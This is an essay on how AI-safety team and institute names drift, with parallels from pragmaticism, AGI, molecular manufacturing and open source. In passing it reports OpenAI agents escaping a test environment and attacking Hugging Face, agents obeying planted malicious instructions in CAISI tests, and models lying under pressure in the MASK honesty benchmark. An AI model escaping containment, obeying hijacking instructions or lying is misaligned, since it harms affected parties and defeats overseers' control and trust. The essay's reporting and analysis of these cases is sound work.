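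OpenAI has closed at least two other teams whose names suggested work on advanced AI. One, the AGI Readiness team, advised the company on whether it and the rest of the world could handle increasingly powerful AI, according to Newsio's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns* (2024). Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving and that OpenAI was disbanding the team. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying its staff were "being distributed among other teams".

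Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI. Obsolete's *End of an Era* treats his departure as a sign that OpenAI "as we knew it, is dead", but it also quotes his view that OpenAI's leaders would not dispute his statement. He distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready in time. He gave three reasons for leaving, none of them a complaint about the closure: he could do more useful research elsewhere, he wanted to be less biased, and he had done what he came to do.

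The team's name was also a poor description of its work. The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness* describes a group responsible for developing safeguards, which sounds like engineers who build protections into a model. If Newsio's description is right, OpenAI lost a source of advice rather than a group of engineers.

### Mission Alignment

The Mission Alignment team's name caused more confusion, because "alignment" referred to OpenAI's mission. Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead the team. Business Today (2024) described his task as making sure OpenAI stayed true to its broader goals. In October 2025, OpenAI introduced him as the head of Mission Alignment at a talk about the company's new structure, where he appeared with its chief strategy officer.

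In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist". Platformer said the team existed to promote the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

Other reporters took the name Mission Alignment to mean AI alignment. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, wrote that OpenAI had formed the team to keep its models "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values". OpenAI's job advertisement describes the separate Alignment team in almost the same words. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, but the Alignment team was already doing technical research while Mission Alignment existed. A member of the Alignment team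 wrote in *Announcing*, a December 2025 post about the team's new research blog, that they had joined in January and found more safety research than they expected.

OpenAI called the closure a "routine reorganisation", according to Panda. Critics see it as part of a retreat from the company's original purpose. A commentary from The Fletcher School discusses it alongside OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from the mission statement it files with the US tax authorities. The closure is reasonable evidence for a complaint about OpenAI's purpose, since the team worked on that purpose, but weak evidence that the company had cut technical research on alignment.

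The company's explanation looked less convincing in August than it had in February. Achiam was supposed to continue studying the effects of AGI in his new role, but Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that he too had left OpenAI by mid-August.

### Government institutes that dropped "safety"

Two governments removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study dangerous capabilities, effects on society, the security of AI systems and the possibility of people losing control of them. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In the announcement, it emphasized chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But the technology secretary, Peter Kyle,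 said the institute's work would not change.

Kyle was mostly right about catastrophic risk. The institute kept testing powerful models, and in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund that started with £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, continued to publish on debate as a way to supervise AI. Someone who saw only the new name might have expected less work on alignment, but there was more. Research on bias is harder to reconcile with Kyle's promise, because the original plan listed biased outputs among the societal effects the institute would study.

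The US change went further. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and that these would no longer limit innovators. CAISI still had to test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Its new tasks included assessing AI from rival countries and opposing foreign rules it considered burdensome to American companies.

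Its publications include both the old work and the new. In late 2024, the US and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 for biological and cyber capabilities, among other things. In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. It also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives.

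The institute was still doing safety research, since an agent that obeys whoever hijacks it is a safety problem by almost any definition. But it now presented the results partly as a contest between American and Chinese products. Britain mainly dropped a subject that the catastrophic-risk meaning of safety had never covered, while the US government also changed the purpose of the research.

### Safetywashing

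A team can keep its name while doing research that no longer fits it. *Safetywashing*, by Richard Ren and colleagues (2024), examines one way this happens, which is that researchers present an ordinary improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety. The study tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything that the model's general capability doesn't already predict:

1. Ren and colleagues collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.
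2. They combined these scores using principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted average that best captures the differences between the models. This one number accounted for about three-quarters of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score.
3. For each safety benchmark, they compared the models' order on that benchmark with their order by capability. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

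The correlation was around 0.8 for three well-known benchmarks: TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods; ETHICS, which tests moral judgment; and MT-Bench, which rates how well a chatbot converses. A company could therefore expect to raise all three scores just by training a larger model. The correlation was strongly negative for a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, since more capable models know more about dangerous subjects.

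The result can also depend on how researchers measure a quality. *Calibration* means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure correlated almost perfectly with capability, while another barely correlated with it. A team that chose the first measure could truthfully report that its new model was much better calibrated.

A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. People are better off with a medical chatbot that repeats fewer falsehoods, even if it improved only because it knows more medicine. Ren and colleagues argue that if a problem shrinks whenever models become more capable, companies will reduce it anyway, so safety researchers add more by working on problems that don't shrink. This argument assumes the pattern will continue in models more capable than any in the study, which a correlation can't establish.

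Ren and colleagues followed up in 2025 with MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy. It uses neutral prompts to establish what a model believes, then gives the model a reason to lie and checks whether its answer contradicts that belief. A model that is sincerely wrong counts as honest. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and many leading ones lied often under pressure. TruthfulQA mixes honesty with accuracy, so a company could have reported rising scores as growing honesty when its models had mostly learned more facts.

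### Checking OpenAI's Preparedness team

An outsider can learn more about a team from its compute, headcount, publications and power to delay a release than from its name. OpenAI's Preparedness team is a good test, because in August 2026 people disagreed about whether it still existed.

Aleksander Mądry set up OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2023, and the company moved him to another research job the next year, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. OpenAI's *Data Scientist, Preparedness* describes the team's task as "identifying, tracking, and preparing for catastrophic risks" from the company's most advanced models. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* adds that the team maintains the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling such risks.

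The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July 2026, weeks after the company's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologized for repeating the report and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

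The newspaper had reported that senior staff in existing teams now handled biological, cyber and other risks. OpenAI said that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that nobody disputes this arrangement. The two accounts differ mostly on whether it still amounts to a team.

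Compute is the hardest of the four to check. The reports on Preparedness don't include a figure. Even though Superalignment was publicly promised compute, outsiders learned how little it had received only because former and current staff talked to reporters. Preparedness may also need less, since testing a finished model usually takes much less compute than training one.

These reports don't give a public headcount for the team either. TNW writes that nobody appears to have lost a job, so the same number of people may be working on the same risks. A change in headcount over time is more informative than a single number. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) relayed a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left. That same month, Google DeepMind's AGI safety team reported that it had grown by 39% in the previous year and another 37% so far that year. The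 OpenAI figure is a critic's estimate and the DeepMind figures come from the team's own summary of its recent work, but they point to very different trends.

Turnover among leaders is easier to follow. Scandinaro came from Anthropic in February 2026, led Preparedness for about five months, then moved to work on the dangers of self-improving AI. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, resigned in July (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*, 2026). Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left the same month. An Axios source described the wider wave of executive departures as a long-overdue clearing out of poor performers. Even if that is fair, a new leader needs time to learn when a test result is serious enough to stop a launch.

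Publications can show whether work continues under another name. If OpenAI keeps publishing detailed test results for biological, cyber and self-improvement risks, the reorganization may have changed little about the research. A lack of published results would be weaker evidence that the work had stopped, because a company has good reason to keep some findings about weapons secret and may have nowhere to publish other work. The Alignment team member who announced the research blog said that much of the team's work was too short or informal for OpenAI's main blog. *Hello World*, the new blog's first post, compares it to a lab notebook.

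A team that tests models before release needs the power to delay them most of all. Even with a hundred researchers and plenty of compute, it can't prevent much if managers launch the model anyway. In 2024, sources told Fortune that OpenAI's staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its release. Nine days may be enough if a model turns out to be harmless, but it leaves little time to fix a serious problem.

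In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that this would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside a research division has less independence and less leverage to block a product. As with the end of the Superalignment team, the move may give safety researchers more influence over a model but also make it harder for them to tell their own boss to stop.

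TNW makes a similar case for splitting up Preparedness, and adds that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. The drawback of splitting it up is that no single team has to judge the model as a whole. For example, a biologist and a hacking expert might each approve a model that is dangerous because it can combine biology and hacking skills.

In early August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on its next model over concern that the model's hacking abilities had reached the level the company calls critical. The Preparedness team had helped build the system for making that decision, and someone at OpenAI evidently still had the power to use it. The company didn't say who, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay came from the team's remaining staff or from executives who would have acted without them.

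## Second names in other fields: pragmaticism, AGI and molecular manufacturing

People in other fields have also coined a second name when the first spread beyond what they meant by it. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined "pragmaticism" in 1905. Around 2002, a few AI researchers coined "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for the original aim of their field, and the engineer Eric Drexler came to rely on "molecular manufacturing" for his idea of nanotechnology. These cases are old enough to show what happened to each new name and to the work it described.

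### Pragmatism and pragmaticism

Peirce, an American logician and scientist, used "pragmatism" in the 1870s for a rule about meaning. The rule was to understand a concept by working out what practical effects its object could conceivably have, and to treat those effects as the whole of the concept. *The Meaning of Pragmatism* (Haack, 2009) quotes his later definition of lithium, which describes which minerals to look for and what to do with them in a laboratory to get a pinkish, silvery globule that floats on gasoline.

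Peirce published the rule in 1878 but left out the name, because "pragmatism" in everyday English then meant officious meddling. His friend William James was the first to use the word in print in its philosophical sense, in 1898. James credited Peirce but said he would interpret the principle more broadly. The Oxford philosopher F. C. S. Schiller then adopted the word for his own views, and literary magazines began using it too.

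Peirce (1905), in *What Pragmatism Is*, compared the word "pragmatism" to a child he had to kiss goodbye. He announced a new word, "pragmaticism", for his original definition and called it "ugly enough to be safe from kidnappers".

Peirce thought people had lost sight of what the rule was for. In the article, an imaginary questioner has heard from a pragmatist that a conception "is to be tested by its practical effects". Peirce replies that his original wording excluded this reading. His rule explains what a claim means, not whether it is true. By this rule, the claim that a medicine cures headaches means that people who took it under certain conditions would recover. Believing the claim may also make patients hopeful, but that is a practical effect of the belief and not part of the claim's meaning. James's view that the true is what is good "in the way of belief" made the two kinds of effect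 easier to confuse.

Peirce also wanted to distance himself from versions of pragmatism that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* calls more "nominalistic". Nominalists hold that only individual things and events are real, and that general tendencies are just ways of talking. Peirce came to disagree. In 1878 he had suggested that if nobody ever scratches a diamond, whether it is hard is only a question of words. In 1905 he called this a serious mistake, because the diamond is hard if it *would* resist scratching.

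By the time Peirce coined "pragmaticism" to protect the "original definition," he read that definition differently. He kept the 1878 wording, but the new word named his mature doctrine. Someone who coins a word to restore an old meaning may restore an improved version of it.

### What Peirce expected a name to do

Besides choosing an ugly name, Peirce wanted philosophy to have a technical vocabulary like that of chemistry or botany, in which each term has one meaning that everyone accepts. Whoever introduced a new idea would have a duty to invent a suitable word for it, and everyone else would have to use the word in that sense. He also suggested fixed prefixes and suffixes, with "-ism" for a doctrine, "-icism" for a stricter version of it and "prope-" for a looser one. "Pragmaticism" follows this scheme, so a philosopher who knew the rules could tell that it was a stricter kind of pragmatism.

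Peirce thought that probably no philosopher had ever given his own doctrine a general name without the name soon acquiring a much broader meaning. He found some of this broadening convenient, and gave "utilitarianism" and "positivism" as examples.

Haack points out that Peirce also believed the meanings of words grow as people learn more, which is hard to reconcile with one exact meaning per word. Peirce answered that people should keep the "essence" of a scientific term unchanged, but he didn't explain what the essence was. Haack's own distinction, between growth and dilution, is more useful. "DNA" came to mean more as biologists discovered what the molecule does and how it is built, so a biologist who uses the word today conveys more than one who used it in 1944. "Pragmatism" was diluted because it came to mean many incompatible things, and a philosopher who uses it today conveys less.

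Peirce was fairly generous to James when he renamed his doctrine. Houser (2010), in *The Increasing Attractiveness of Classical Pragmatism*, quotes a letter from the same year in which Peirce proposed using "pragmatism" loosely for "Schiller, James, Dewey, Royce, and the rest of us". He counted himself a pragmatist in that broad sense and, more narrowly, a pragmaticist. He sounded more irritated in a manuscript for *A Neglected Argument* (1908), where he joked that pragmatism was the only doctrine ever put forward that couldn't be defined, and said he had therefore given his method "a less distinguished designation".

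### What happened to pragmaticism

"Pragmaticism" has kept its meaning for more than a century. Soon after Peirce coined it, a dictionary supplement defined it as "a special and limited form of pragmatism", and philosophers still use it for his version. But few people outside the study of Peirce have had any use for the word.

Even philosophers who preferred Peirce's doctrine didn't always call it "pragmaticism". Houser mentions that Richard Robin and H. O. Mounce considered Peirce's pragmatism the authentic kind but called it "classical pragmatism". Houser uses the same phrase for the broad movement that includes James and Dewey, so their name is ambiguous in a way that "pragmaticism" wasn't.

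The doctrine had some success. According to Houser, at the height of analytic philosophy, its practitioners sometimes approved only of Peirce's pragmatism, because it was technical and logical. But they valued it as a form of pragmatism, and the new name doesn't seem to have helped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatism* (2008) reports that the wider movement declined over the first two-thirds of the twentieth century and has revived since the 1970s. Houser thinks the broad version now attracts philosophers because it covers much more of life. Pragmaticism deals only with the meaning of intellectual concepts, and Peirce admitted that his maxim had nothing to offer on beauty or moral virtue.

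Peirce's new name, "pragmaticism", also failed to preserve the original meaning of "pragmatism". Haack complains that Richard Rorty, probably the best-known pragmatist of the late twentieth century, had little use for objective truth, which Peirce had cared about a great deal. By renaming his doctrine, Peirce gave up some of his claim to define "pragmatism", but he probably lost little, since he had few means of enforcing that claim.

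### Artificial general intelligence

"Artificial intelligence" was originally an ambitious name. The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, who introduced it, hoped to build machines that could simulate every feature of intelligence. This proved much harder than they expected, and most researchers turned to particular tasks, such as playing chess or diagnosing diseases. They kept the name, so by 2000 a program that could only play chess counted as AI.

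Around 2002, Ben Goertzel, a researcher who still wanted to build a machine with broad abilities, needed a title for a book he was editing with Cassio Pennachin. In a 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he recalls that their working title was "Real AI", which he thought was too controversial because it implied that everyone else's AI was fake. He asked friends for suggestions, and his former employee Shane Legg, who later cofounded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. Goertzel didn't love the name but preferred it to the alternatives.

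One of these was "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil used for roughly the same thing. Goertzel objected that the term implied existing systems were "weak", which seemed needlessly insulting to their builders. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, for example, played chess well. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for the claim that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

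Goertzel therefore took nearly the opposite approach from Peirce and looked for a name that other researchers could accept without feeling insulted. "AGI" kept the familiar letters of "AI" and added a link to psychology, where "general intelligence" is the ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant machines that could replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation, from running a factory to planning a battle. Legg and Goertzel seem to have reached the phrase independently, and it spread through their circle rather than his.

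### How AGI succeeded as a name

According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the term AGI became popular among computer scientists who were frustrated with the direction of their field. The technology blog web3.lu (2013) says the new name was necessary for research that still pursued "the Grand AI Dream", and reports that Goertzel and three others organized an AGI research institute fifty years after Dartmouth. Temple University's web page *Artificial General Intelligence* describes general-purpose AI as "less taboo" by then, though still far from popular.

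Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while IBM gives 2007. Researchers then held conferences on AGI, and Legg and his cofounders started DeepMind in 2010 with general intelligence as the goal. OpenAI, founded in 2015, put AGI in its mission statement. Some of the world's richest companies now say they are trying to build AGI, a term that began as a compromise title for an academic book.

The name was only part of the reason for this. Investors put so much money into AGI mainly because large neural networks began to work, and they would have done so under almost any name. Most of the money also went to companies whose methods differed from those Goertzel favored. But the term gave the founders of those companies a respectable way to state an aim that had recently embarrassed much of the profession. If they had said they were building "Real AI", they would have started an argument with the people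 they wanted to hire.

### How AGI became disputed

Goertzel noticed early that the term "AGI" had weak points. No real system can be completely general, because every system is better at some problems than others. "Intelligence" was no clearer, and he mentioned a paper, coauthored by Legg, that had collected more than 70 definitions of it. He still thought the term was good enough. While no machine came close to qualifying, disagreements about where the boundary lay mattered little.

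Large language models made the boundary of AGI matter. A chatbot that can discuss medieval law and write a computer program is far more general than Deep Blue, but it may still fail at something a child finds easy. Scientific American reports that some eminent computer scientists have argued that such models are already AGI. Others conclude from these failures that the models aren't close.

Companies also gained a financial interest in how AGI was defined. In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a definition based on whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. That may be a sensible way to decide when a contract ends, but it has little to do with what Legg and Goertzel meant, since a narrow system could be very profitable and a general one could lose money.

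In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Legg and other researchers at Google DeepMind proposed grading systems by how well they perform and how many kinds of task they can do, instead of simply labelling them "AGI" or "not AGI". They classified ChatGPT as "emerging AGI", the lowest level above no AI. The grades are more informative than a yes-or-no label, but they also allow a company to use the word "AGI" for a product that falls far short of the original ambition.

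### GPT-6 Astra and the word AGI

The dispute intensified in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules players must discover without instructions. People can solve all of the puzzles. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reported two scores from the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference came from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test and helps manage what the model has seen so far. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is meant for comparing models from different companies, and 99.9% with one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. OpenAI said Astra "saturates" the benchmark. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The Next Web summed up the objection in a headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number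 came from a harness, not the model*.

The headline depends on what should count as the intelligent system. Someone who wants to know how much the model can do with ordinary help will prefer the lower score, while someone who plans to use the whole product may care more about the higher one. But if the designers of a harness solved part of the problem, the higher score credits the model with their work.

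Even a score that everyone accepted would settle the question only under some definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The ARC Prize Foundation has described it as the ability to learn new skills efficiently outside a system's training data. The table compares these with the two earlier uses.

| Source of the definition | What an AGI can do | What Astra's scores show |
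|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation | Very little |
| Goertzel and Pennachin, about 2002 | Many kinds of thing, at the human level and beyond | Strong performance on one kind of task |
| OpenAI, 2018 | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Very little |
| ARC Prize Foundation | Learn new skills efficiently | Direct evidence, though it depends on the harness |

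The benchmark's name makes the confusion worse, because a reader who sees 99.9% on a test called ARC-AGI can easily conclude that the system is 99.9% of the way to AGI. The Spanish newspaper Expansión headlined an article "AGI has arrived", though it also reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed the claim. Marcus and an enthusiast could agree on both of Astra's scores and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

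People who want to describe something clearly beyond today's systems have meanwhile turned to "superintelligence", which has begun to widen as well.

### Nanotechnology before the funding programs

Drexler made "nanotechnology" famous with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He used the word to mean building things with control over individual molecules. Tiny machines that he called *assemblers* would position a reactive molecule so that it bonded only in the right place. By repeating this step many times, they could build complicated objects, including more assemblers. Ribosomes in living cells already do something similar, using genetic instructions to join amino acids one at a time into a protein.

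Drexler expected cheap manufacturing and extraordinary medicine, but he also warned that self-copying machines might spread out of control, a danger that became known as "gray goo". People who disliked his predictions could dismiss the whole subject as science fiction.

Drexler had not invented the word. The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had used "nano-technology" in 1974 for machining materials to a precision of about a nanometer, a billionth of a meter. Taniguchi's sense was closer than Drexler's to the later, broader one. Drexler could say that he had popularized the word for a particular vision, but not that it had always meant that. People who say that "alignment" once meant preventing extinction are in a similar position.

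The term "molecular manufacturing" is also older than the funding programs that later led Drexler to depend on it. He used it in his 1992 technical book *Nanosystems* for what he saw as the central part of nanotechnology. It became a replacement only when "nanotechnology" came to mean so many other things that he needed another name for his own subject.

### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

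President Bill Clinton announced the US National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) in January 2000. The program defined nanotechnology mainly by size, as work on matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometers, where materials can have unusual properties. Sunscreen particles, fabric coatings, catalysts and parts of computer chips could all qualify, so a chemist who already studied small particles could now apply for nanotechnology funding without changing subject.

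There were scientific reasons for this definition, since materials often behave differently at that scale and researchers from separate disciplines could use the same microscopes. It also gave a large group of scientists a reason to protect the word's reputation. They had little to gain from Drexler's assemblers, and their research could suffer if the public associated it with gray goo. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy described self-replicating nanotechnology as a threat to human survival in a widely read Wired essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*.

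Drexler described the result in *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding* (2004). The title refers to the physicist Richard Feynman, whose 1959 lecture about arranging atoms one by one had inspired supporters of both kinds of nanotechnology. Drexler argued that researchers first broadened the word until it covered almost anything with very small features, and that leaders of the funded field then tried to exclude the project that had made the word exciting. He was an interested party, but the NNI's definition and its supporters' arguments are consistent with much of his account.

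### Drexler's exchange with Smalley

The most prominent of those supporters was Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon. In a 2001 Scientific American article, he gave two reasons why assemblers could not work. He argued that a machine would have to control all the atoms around the place where a bond forms to control a chemical reaction, and that there isn't room for that many manipulators. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that atoms would cling to the manipulator and not let go where they were supposed to.

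Drexler replied in open letters, and Chemical & Engineering News published an exchange between him and Smalley on 1 December 2003. Drexler said he had never proposed separate fingers for every atom. Enzymes and ribosomes assemble molecules reliably without them. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which limits what they can make, so machines that used something like enzymes couldn't build most of the products Drexler promised. If the machines used some other chemistry, Drexler had to explain what it was. Drexler described machines that would bring reactive molecules together in a controlled position, without a liquid. Smalley thought this ignored how complicated real reactions are.

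Drexler was right that Smalley's argument about fingers misrepresented his proposal. Smalley was also right to ask for a detailed account of the chemistry, since the existence of ribosomes doesn't show that a very different machine can build a very different product. Neither had an experiment that could settle the dispute.

Smalley objected to the publicity as well as the chemistry, telling Drexler that he and the people around him had "scared our children". Assemblers would be no danger if they couldn't work, so Smalley could protect the funded field by showing that they were impossible. That gave him a motive, but it doesn't make his chemistry wrong.

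### Whether the second name made exclusion easier

Two days after the exchange appeared, President George W. Bush signed a law that authorized about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. An earlier House version included a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The final law replaced it with a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them. Chemists already knew that self-assembly happened. Drexler's supporters blamed lobbying by the nanotechnology industry for the change.

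The separate name made this substitution simple, because legislators could remove two words and leave the rest of the program untouched. If "nanotechnology" had still meant what Drexler meant by it, they could not have funded nanotechnology while excluding his idea. But the House could ask for the study only because the idea had its own name. By 2003, companies were already selling products as "nanotechnology," so a request to study its feasibility would have made no sense.

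The lack of experimental evidence was probably a bigger obstacle than the name. Smalley's 2001 attack on "nanobots" didn't depend on Drexler's preferred term, and there was still no working assembler. Despite the change in the law, the National Research Council's 2006 report, *A Matter of Size*, considered Drexler's proposals. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, accuracy or efficiency of such manufacturing systems, and recommended funding researchers who could link the theory to experiments. With stronger experimental evidence, Drexler's supporters would have had a good case for funding under either name.

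Drexler changed terms again in *Radical Abundance* (2013), where he wrote of "atomically precise manufacturing", which drops "molecular" and describes a measurable quality of the product. The US Department of Energy later funded some research under that name, though on a tiny scale compared with the NNI. Chemists have made great progress with artificial molecular machines and structures folded from DNA, but they usually present this work as chemistry or bioengineering, not as a step toward assemblers.

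### Keeping a meaning and gaining support

The second names had very different fates.

| Second name | Did it keep its meaning? | Did the work gain support? |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmaticism | Yes, mostly among specialists | Some, usually as a form of pragmatism |
| AGI | No, people now dispute what qualifies | Yes, on an enormous scale |
| Molecular manufacturing | Largely | Little, and partly under other names |

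One might conclude that a name can keep its meaning or attract support, but not both. The argument for ugly names like "notkilleveryoneism" supports this, since people are tempted to apply a word that brings in money or attention to whatever they already do. The name "pragmaticism" brought little of either, and a scientist with a new fabric coating had no reason to call it molecular manufacturing when "nanotechnology" was available and better funded.

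But these are only three cases, and the names differed in more than their appeal. AGI spread alongside a technology that worked, while Drexler's assemblers remained a proposal. If the situations had been reversed, "molecular manufacturing" might now be a common marketing term with a disputed meaning, and "AGI" might be a book title that only specialists remember. An obscure term can keep its original meaning even if it was poorly chosen.

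A second name can't do much for a group whose rivals hold the first one and benefit from keeping the group out. Drexler wanted the people who controlled nanotechnology funding to recognize his subject as the original nanotechnology, but they wanted nothing to do with it. Peirce, by contrast, presented pragmaticism as a kind of pragmatism and remained on good terms with most other pragmatists. AGI researchers could still say they worked on AI, and their name didn't imply criticism of their colleagues.

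No one in any of the three fields had the authority to decide who was using the word correctly. Peirce had imagined a congress of philosophers that would agree on rules for terminology, but he admitted in 1905 that he had waited many years for a good occasion to propose his ideas and had finally "dragged them in over head and shoulders".

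## Names with an enforced definition: open source and gain-of-function research

Some replacement names come with a written definition and an organization that applies it, both of which Peirce lacked. "Open source" has had both since 1998, and the US government has written four definitions of risky pathogen research since 2017 because "gain-of-function" covers too much. "Free software" confused newcomers from the start, and "gain-of-function" was a broad laboratory term before anyone wanted to regulate a small part of what it covers, so neither case is purely an attempt to reclaim a diluted word.

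### From free software to open source

Free software is software that its users may run, study, change and pass on. The programmer Richard Stallman started the free software movement in the 1980s, and by "free" he meant freedom, not price. In *How I coined the term 'open source'*, Peterson (2018) recalls that newcomers kept thinking it meant price, and that explaining the difference shifted the conversation from software to beer. She ran the Foresight Institute, a think tank on nanotechnology and AI, and Drexler was one of the first people she tried the term "open source" on.

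That was in February 1998, when Netscape was preparing to release the code of its web browser. At a strategy meeting on 5 February, Peterson's ally Todd Anderson used "open source" in a sentence about something else, without proposing it as a term. A few minutes later another participant used it too, apparently without noticing. Netscape and the publisher O'Reilly had adopted it by the end of the month.

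Peterson says the problem with "free software" was confusion about price and that nobody raised political issues. The Open Source Initiative (2006), or OSI, which formed that same month to promote the new term, gives a different account. It says people at the strategy session wanted to make a business case and to distinguish it from a "philosophically- and politically-focused label". Peterson was explaining her own reasons for wanting a new term, and the others may have had different ones. Eric Raymond, who cofounded OSI, wrote in a comment under her article that he had valued the phrase for being "ideologically neutral".

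### The definition and the license reviewers

OSI adapted its definition from the rules of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. *The Open Source Definition* (2006) sets ten criteria for a software license, the terms on which an owner lets other people use a program. Four of the main requirements are:

- Anyone may sell the program or give it away as part of a larger collection, without paying a royalty.
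- The source code, which is the version programmers write and edit, must be available in the form they would prefer for making changes.
- People may change the program and distribute the result on the same terms.
- The license may not exclude any person, group or field of work, including business and genetic research.

Suppose a company publishes its code and lets people do anything with it except run a competing service. The license doesn't meet the definition of open source because it excludes a field of work. Programmers usually call such software "source-available".

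*The License Review process* (2006) explains how OSI applies the definition:

1. Someone submits a license to a public mailing list and states that it meets the definition.
2. Anyone may comment, normally for 60 days. The submitter can't edit the license during this time and has to withdraw it to make changes.
3. A committee decides whether the discussion has reached a consensus and makes a recommendation.
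4. OSI's board votes.

Reviewers may reject a license because they agree that it doesn't ensure software freedom, even if they can't identify any of the ten criteria that it breaks. Past approvals of similar terms don't bind them. This makes loopholes harder to find, but it also makes "open source" in OSI's sense partly dependent on the judgment of whoever takes part in the review.

### Stallman's objection

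In *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, Stallman accepts that "free software" and "open source" cover almost the same range of programs, but objects that the terms express different values. He sees free software as a movement for freedom and justice, and open source as mainly about practical advantage.

The difference matters when a proprietary program works better than the free one. A person who chose open source for its quality has a reason to switch. Stallman would still refuse to use the proprietary program, because it denies its users their freedom however well it runs. The version of his essay in Communications of the ACM has a section titled "Powerful, Reliable Software Can Be Bad".

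He is right that the definition left this out. It sets criteria for licenses, so a company can meet them all without caring about freedom. But the overlap he concedes is also impressive, since companies that wanted nothing to do with his politics ended up releasing software on nearly the terms he had asked for. A similar definition of AI existential safety might keep the research the same while the people doing it stopped caring about extinction. Whether that would be a loss depends on how often their motives would change what they did.

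### Enforcement without a trademark

OSI originally planned to control the name legally. In *OSI Launch*, it said its mission would be to "own and defend the Open Source trademark". By June 1999 its trademark application had lapsed. In *Announcement of `OSI Certified Open Source' mark*, Raymond (1999) wrote that there was virtually no chance of registering the phrase because it was too descriptive, and that this was partly a result of OSI's success in making the idea popular.

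The Open Source Initiative (OSI) introduced a certification mark instead. In a note attached to an early copy of the definition, OSI admitted that the term "has lost some precision" and that only the mark could assure people a license conformed. The lawyer Mitchell (2020), in *Open Source Property*, points out that OSI owns the words "open source" only as part of longer registered marks. OSI can therefore use trademark law to stop a company from falsely claiming OSI certification, but not from calling its software open source.

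A company may still face legal action for false advertising. The database company Neo4j added a restriction to a standard open source license, and sued when others removed it and advertised their version as "free and open-source". In 2022 a US appeals court agreed that the claim was false, because the license let them remove only restrictions that an intermediate user had added, not Neo4j's own.

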